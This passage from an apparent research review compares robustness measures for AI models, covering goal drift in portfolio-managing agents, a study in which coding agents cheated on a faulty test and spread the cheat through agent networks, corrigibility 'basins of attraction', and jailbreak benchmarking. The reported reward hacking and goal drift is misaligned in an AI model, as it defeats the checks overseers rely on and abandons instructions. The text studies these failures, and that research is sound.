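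*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of arguments and precedent on models managing a stock portfolio. The models were told to maximise profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Drift was roughly the share of the budget in the wrong stocks, so a model could return to zero. All the newer models stayed at or near zero for 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over the previous 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered within ten steps.

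The new models were given the old portfolio as well as the old conversation, so to recover they had to sell what GPT-4o-mini had bought. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they already held. Some of the lasting change therefore came from existing holdings rather than from how the model interpreted its goal.

The direction of a push also matters. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but kept following instructions that supported those values.

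### One accepted cheat

A very short precedent can change how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

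The 7% is not quite the right baseline, because the team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence alone added, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. In a separate experiment that included the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Vaid also varied the label while leaving the code unchanged. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so the label works partly as permission. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, probably in part because the cheat showed them code that passed the test.

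Vaid did not insert random text of the same length, so the comparison with meaningless text has to come from other experiments. In those, 70 random words left GPT-4o-mini's text at or below the floor, and random strings changed few of the newer models' verdicts. A random sample of inserted texts would almost never include the harmful case, which here is a working cheat marked as accepted. The same is true of random changes to a model's weights.

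The cheating lasted mainly when agents could still read the earlier conversation. After the first problem, agents got a new one with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

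Cheating also spread between agents without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one persistent cheater planted in each network, and showed each agent the latest code from six neighbours. Over four rounds, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating by the last round. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not carry over as it had within a single conversation.

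The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

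## What the cases share and where they differ

Every case so far perturbs a system and checks whether its label changes, but the results are different kinds of quantities. A power grid's basin stability is the share of perturbations the grid recovers from, VISAGE is closer to a distance, and a jailbreak count is a bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

| Case | What is perturbed | How perturbations are drawn | What counts as a flip | Does anything return? | Kind of result |
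|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Phase and frequency of a node | At random within a set range | Grid loses synchrony | Yes | Volume; separate searches for the worst case |
| Ring of oscillators | All phases | Uniformly, or in random directions | New winding number | Yes | All three |
| Sphere packings | All positions | Random walk from the packing | Different packing | Yes | Volume |
| Local volume of a network | All weights | Random directions, favouring long ones | Average outputs change too much | No | Volume |
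| Safety basin | All weights | Steps along a few random lines | Model complies with harmful requests | No | Roughly a typical distance |
| Smoothing | All weights | Gaussian noise | Unsafe answer | No | Volume, converted into a worst-case limit for the noisy average |
| Jailbreaks | Wording of a request | Attackers' searches, paraphrases, repeated tries | Judge finds the answer harmful | No | Bound on the worst case, or a tail forecast |
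| Moral verdicts | Wording of a dilemma | Another model follows fixed instructions | New verdict | No | Volume |
| Running conversations | Text inserted midway | Passages from other runs | Different cluster at the end | Sometimes | Typical distance, in tokens |

The word "volume" is used most loosely for text, where it means only the share of rewordings that left the label unchanged. That share depends on the rule used to generate the rewordings.

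All of the cases, from sphere packings to jailbreaks, also depend on an accurate label.

### Whether anything returns

A fixed model that answers one prompt has no attractor, because nothing undoes a change to its prompt or its weights.

The difference between a power grid and a model matters most for repeated pushes. If a grid absorbs a push and has time to settle, it is back where it started when the next push comes, but changes to a model's weights add up. Ten changes of length $d$ in the same direction move the weights by $10d$. Ten independent random changes of that length move them by about $\sqrt{10}\,d \approx 3.2d$, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Testing one round of fine-tuning and finding it harmless therefore doesn't show that ten rounds are harmless.

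A model's behaviour can change over the course of training or a conversation, so it makes sense to ask what it returns to after a perturbation. If it returns to its behaviour before alignment, as the fine-tuning studies suggest, a wide basin of attraction would be bad, because the model would revert to that behaviour from a wide range of states.

### Values that correct themselves

People who debate AI alignment also use "basin of attraction" in another sense, to ask whether an AI with nearly right values would correct the remaining errors.

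The idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who applied it to *corrigible* AI, which helps its overseers correct it. Suppose such an AI slightly underestimates how much its overseer cares about privacy. It still knows that the overseer would want this mistake fixed, so it helps. AIs that start with different, slightly wrong preferences would then end up with the same corrected ones.

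Wei Dai questions this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* The overseer's own values may also be wrong, for example because the overseer has no interest in arguments against them, and an AI that defers to this overseer could preserve the error. Concluding that the AI and the overseer together are safe requires assuming a broad basin around the values that humans ought to have. But if that basin exists, an AI that learns human values directly could also start slightly wrong and converge on the right ones, so the argument would no longer favour corrigibility over other approaches.

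The case for such a basin depends on the AI being willing to change its own goals and caring what people want, so that the changes aim at human values. Each revision must also bring it closer to those values on balance, without moving it out of the basin along the way. Meeting this last condition takes considerable ability, because working out what people value and building it into an AI is a hard research project. A well-meaning AI could therefore lie outside the basin because it knows too little.

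A simple model shows what "closer on balance" requires. Let $e_t$ be the error in the AI's values after $t$ revisions, and suppose each revision removes a share $r$ of the error and adds a new error $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-r)\,e_t + a.$$

If each revision removes a fraction $r$ of the error $e$ and adds a fixed amount $a$, the error settles at $a/r$. For example, removing 20% and adding 0.01 each time gives 0.05. With a constant $r$, any larger starting error shrinks to that level, so there is no edge beyond which revisions add more error than they remove. Such an edge appears if an AI with worse values is also much worse at spotting its mistakes, so that $r$ falls quickly as $e$ grows.

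Someone replying to Dai guesses that a broad basin exists if people are careful enough, but that it is very thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. They think specific value questions are easier to get wrong than broad principles of reasoning, and expect good principles to be self-correcting. If so, an AI could recover from many mistaken opinions, but perhaps not from a small fault in how it recognises mistakes. Like the flower, such a basin could have a large volume and still have an edge close by.

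Jeremy Gillen is more pessimistic in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but they can't learn there how the ship will fare in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers likewise fix the faults they can see, and then have no visible faults left to learn from. Training on examples of bad behaviour removes the behaviour but may leave its cause in place. Gillen grants that better tests help somewhat, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. If he is right, the pull toward better values corrects only faults that someone can detect.

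None of the measurements in the table directly tests self-correction. The studies of weights and prompts don't involve any revision of values, and in the conversation studies the text changes but the model doesn't edit its own goals. More fundamentally, basin stability counts returns to the original state, whereas self-correction requires leaving that state for a better one. If a model's values are slightly wrong, a high score would mean it keeps returning to those wrong values. A direct test might give several models deliberately distorted values, have each one help train its successor, and check whether later generations converge on the values the developers intended.

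### Matching the measure to the exposure

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, but one odd string makes it fail every time. Someone who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts a year has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that year. The average failure rate over ordinary prompts is the right measure for this person, who will never type the odd string by accident.

A company that answers a billion prompts a day should expect about a thousand failures daily. It needs to know the tail risk to judge how many more failures one widely shared prompt could add. Anyone worried about users who send the same request repeatedly also needs to know the tail risk.

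An attacker who searches for a string that flips the model's values needs to find only one. The relevant measure is therefore the smallest perturbation that flips the values, among the changes this attacker can make. Those changes include fine-tuning if anyone can download the weights.

The best argument for volume estimates is that they take little compute and have a known sampling error. Researchers can give every model the same random rewordings, so a difference between two models can't be due to someone attacking one of them harder. The rewordings also needn't resemble known attacks, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for image classifiers in *PRBench*. They call the share of random changes that leave a correct label intact *probabilistic robustness*, and argue that many applications only need to keep the risk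 of error below an acceptable level.

Knowing the sampling error helps less when failures are rare. Zhang and colleagues apply 100 random changes to each image and, for one of their scores, count the image as robust if its label stays correct under at least 99 of them. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

The best argument for worst-case counts is that an adversary does not sample at random. *A Research Agenda* (2019) argues that shrinking the total volume of a model's errors does not defend against an attacker whose inputs depend on one another. Such an attacker can find one error and submit it repeatedly. If a developer makes errors ten times rarer, a random search takes ten times as long to find the first one, but the attacker then succeeds as often as before.

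Worst-case tests can also be compared across models. For *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on image classifiers. To keep developers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack, they also invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks tailored to particular models, especially where AutoAttack's results suggested that it had overestimated a model's robustness.

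A fixed set of attacks can fall well short of the worst case. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 prompts, first unaltered and then under eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. This can't happen in the worst case, because an attacker can always send the original prompt. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including judge errors, systems that failed to understand the altered prompts, and systems that refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak. Their averages measure how well systems withstand known attacks, but not the smallest change that would make a system fail.

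### Do the two kinds of measure rank models alike?

If volume estimates rank models in the same order as worst-case tests, one could choose between models using whichever measure takes less compute. No study appears to have ranked many language models by both and reported the correlation. The comparisons of VISAGE with the damage from fine-tuning covered only a handful of models.

The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues scored 229 of them on both kinds of robustness. They conclude that training against attacks usually improves both, while training on random noise helps a classifier absorb a larger share of random changes but hardly helps against strong attacks. The table shows six of ten classifiers that share one architecture but differ in their training. The photographs are from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

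| Training method | Random changes absorbed | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.64% | 0% |
| Random noise | 99.12% | 0% |
| Attacks, aimed at the share absorbed (AT-PR) | 99.68% | 44.01% |
| Attacks, standard method (PGD) | 99.63% | 46.34% |
| Attacks, clean logit pairing | 99.53% | 49.05% |
| Attacks, adversarial logit pairing | 99.27% | 48.41% |

The noise-trained classifier absorbs only half a percentage point fewer random changes than the PGD one, yet AutoAttack defeats it on every image.

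Across all ten classifiers, the published scores for random changes and for attacks have a rank correlation of 0.34. Among the seven trained against attacks, the correlation is $-0.88$, so the classifiers that absorbed more random changes tended to do worse under attack. With random changes four times as large, it is $-0.68$. The random-change score covers only images that the classifier labels correctly when unchanged, while the attack score covers all images. When both scores are calculated on the correctly labeled images, the two rankings of these seven classifiers are almost exactly reversed.

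Seven classifiers of one type are too few to establish a general rule, and their shares differ by less than half a point. But the result shows that a positive correlation across very different models can hide the opposite pattern among the best ones, which are usually the ones developers choose between.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared tampering with a language model's weights and internal signals to attacks on its prompts. The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, producing 65 versions. The effects of several kinds of tampering correlated with those of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions.

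Most of this tampering was deliberate, so the study mainly compares one kind of attack with another. Removing some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text are closer to undirected changes, and their effects also correlated with those of prompt attacks, which is mildly encouraging for volume estimates. But neither change is random, and the 65 versions are mostly successive stages of eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

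Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks on nine models with different refusal training. There could still be one, because with only nine models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on plain requests and reports a "substantial reshuffling" of the safety rankings when jailbreaks are added. Llama models that had looked safe on plain requests gave harmful answers at least several times as often under attack, while Claude models held up well. A model's average on plain requests can therefore be a poor guide to its rank under attack. But plain requests are not random perturbations, so the result doesn't settle whether volume and worst-case measures agree.

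Even two tests of the same kind can rank models differently. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, ranked 24 models on fixed safety prompts and on newly generated ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. It was $-0.016$ when the fixed set mixed refusal tests with tests for harmful language in a model's output, and 0.670 when they counted only the refusal tests. The second value means that about five pairs in six were in the same order. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models under several harm tests and found that the safest and least safe models kept their places fairly well, while one in the middle moved across nine ranks.

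A study that compares volume rankings with worst-case rankings should repeat each measurement. If two volume estimates from fresh rewordings rank only five pairs in six the same way, neither is likely to agree with a worst-case test much more often than that.

### What a combined report would contain

Each exposure needs a different measure, so a developer could publish several numbers side by side. The entries below are for an imaginary model.

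| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation distribution | 2,000 harmful requests, each reworded once by volunteers; default system prompt |
| Share absorbed | 99.2% still refused (95% interval 98.8% to 99.6%) |
| Stochastic floor | 0.3% of answers flip when the request is unchanged |
| Tail estimate | Worst of 100,000 prompts fails about once in 200 tries (plausible range 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000) |
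| Best attack found | 122 of 200 requests within 10 queries, 168 within 1,000; adaptive search in plain English |
| Judge | Named model; people confirmed 85% of the answers it flagged |

A description of the distribution has to include who wrote the rewordings and what they started from. If each request appears in several rewordings, the interval should be calculated with those rewordings treated as a group. The tail estimate needs its own interval, which will usually be much wider than the one for the average.

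Reports of attack results should include the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tests attackers with budgets from 0 to 10 queries to the model and runs each combination of model, attack and benchmark with ten random seeds. This gives a curve of success against budget instead of a single rate, and the repeated runs show how much the results depend on chance. The count at zero queries shows how much an attacker can achieve without feedback from the model.

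Researchers should not report only the best attack's result either. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, and that success varies a lot between them. They ask researchers to report how sensitive an attack is to its settings and how many of the requests it can succeed on are missed when only one setting is used. For example, two settings that each work on 40 of 100 requests may together work on anything from 40 to 80, depending on how much the two sets of requests overlap.

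The judge, or scoring procedure, belongs in the report because the choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), eight attacks on three models had an average success rate of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on which of three scoring procedures was used. One attack had the highest success rate of the eight under one procedure, at 52.7%, but a rate of 6.7% under another. The ranking of the attacks changed with the procedure, though the same model was the most vulnerable under all three.

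A measure of ability should accompany these safety results, because, as Maple and colleagues note, a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

A single score combining the entries could be misleading. Zhang and colleagues compute one for image classifiers by rescaling each measure between the worst and best values in the comparison and adding them up, with training time and accuracy included. Under such a rule, fast training can offset a failure under a small perturbation. A model's score can also change when someone adds another model to the comparison, even if the model itself stays the same.
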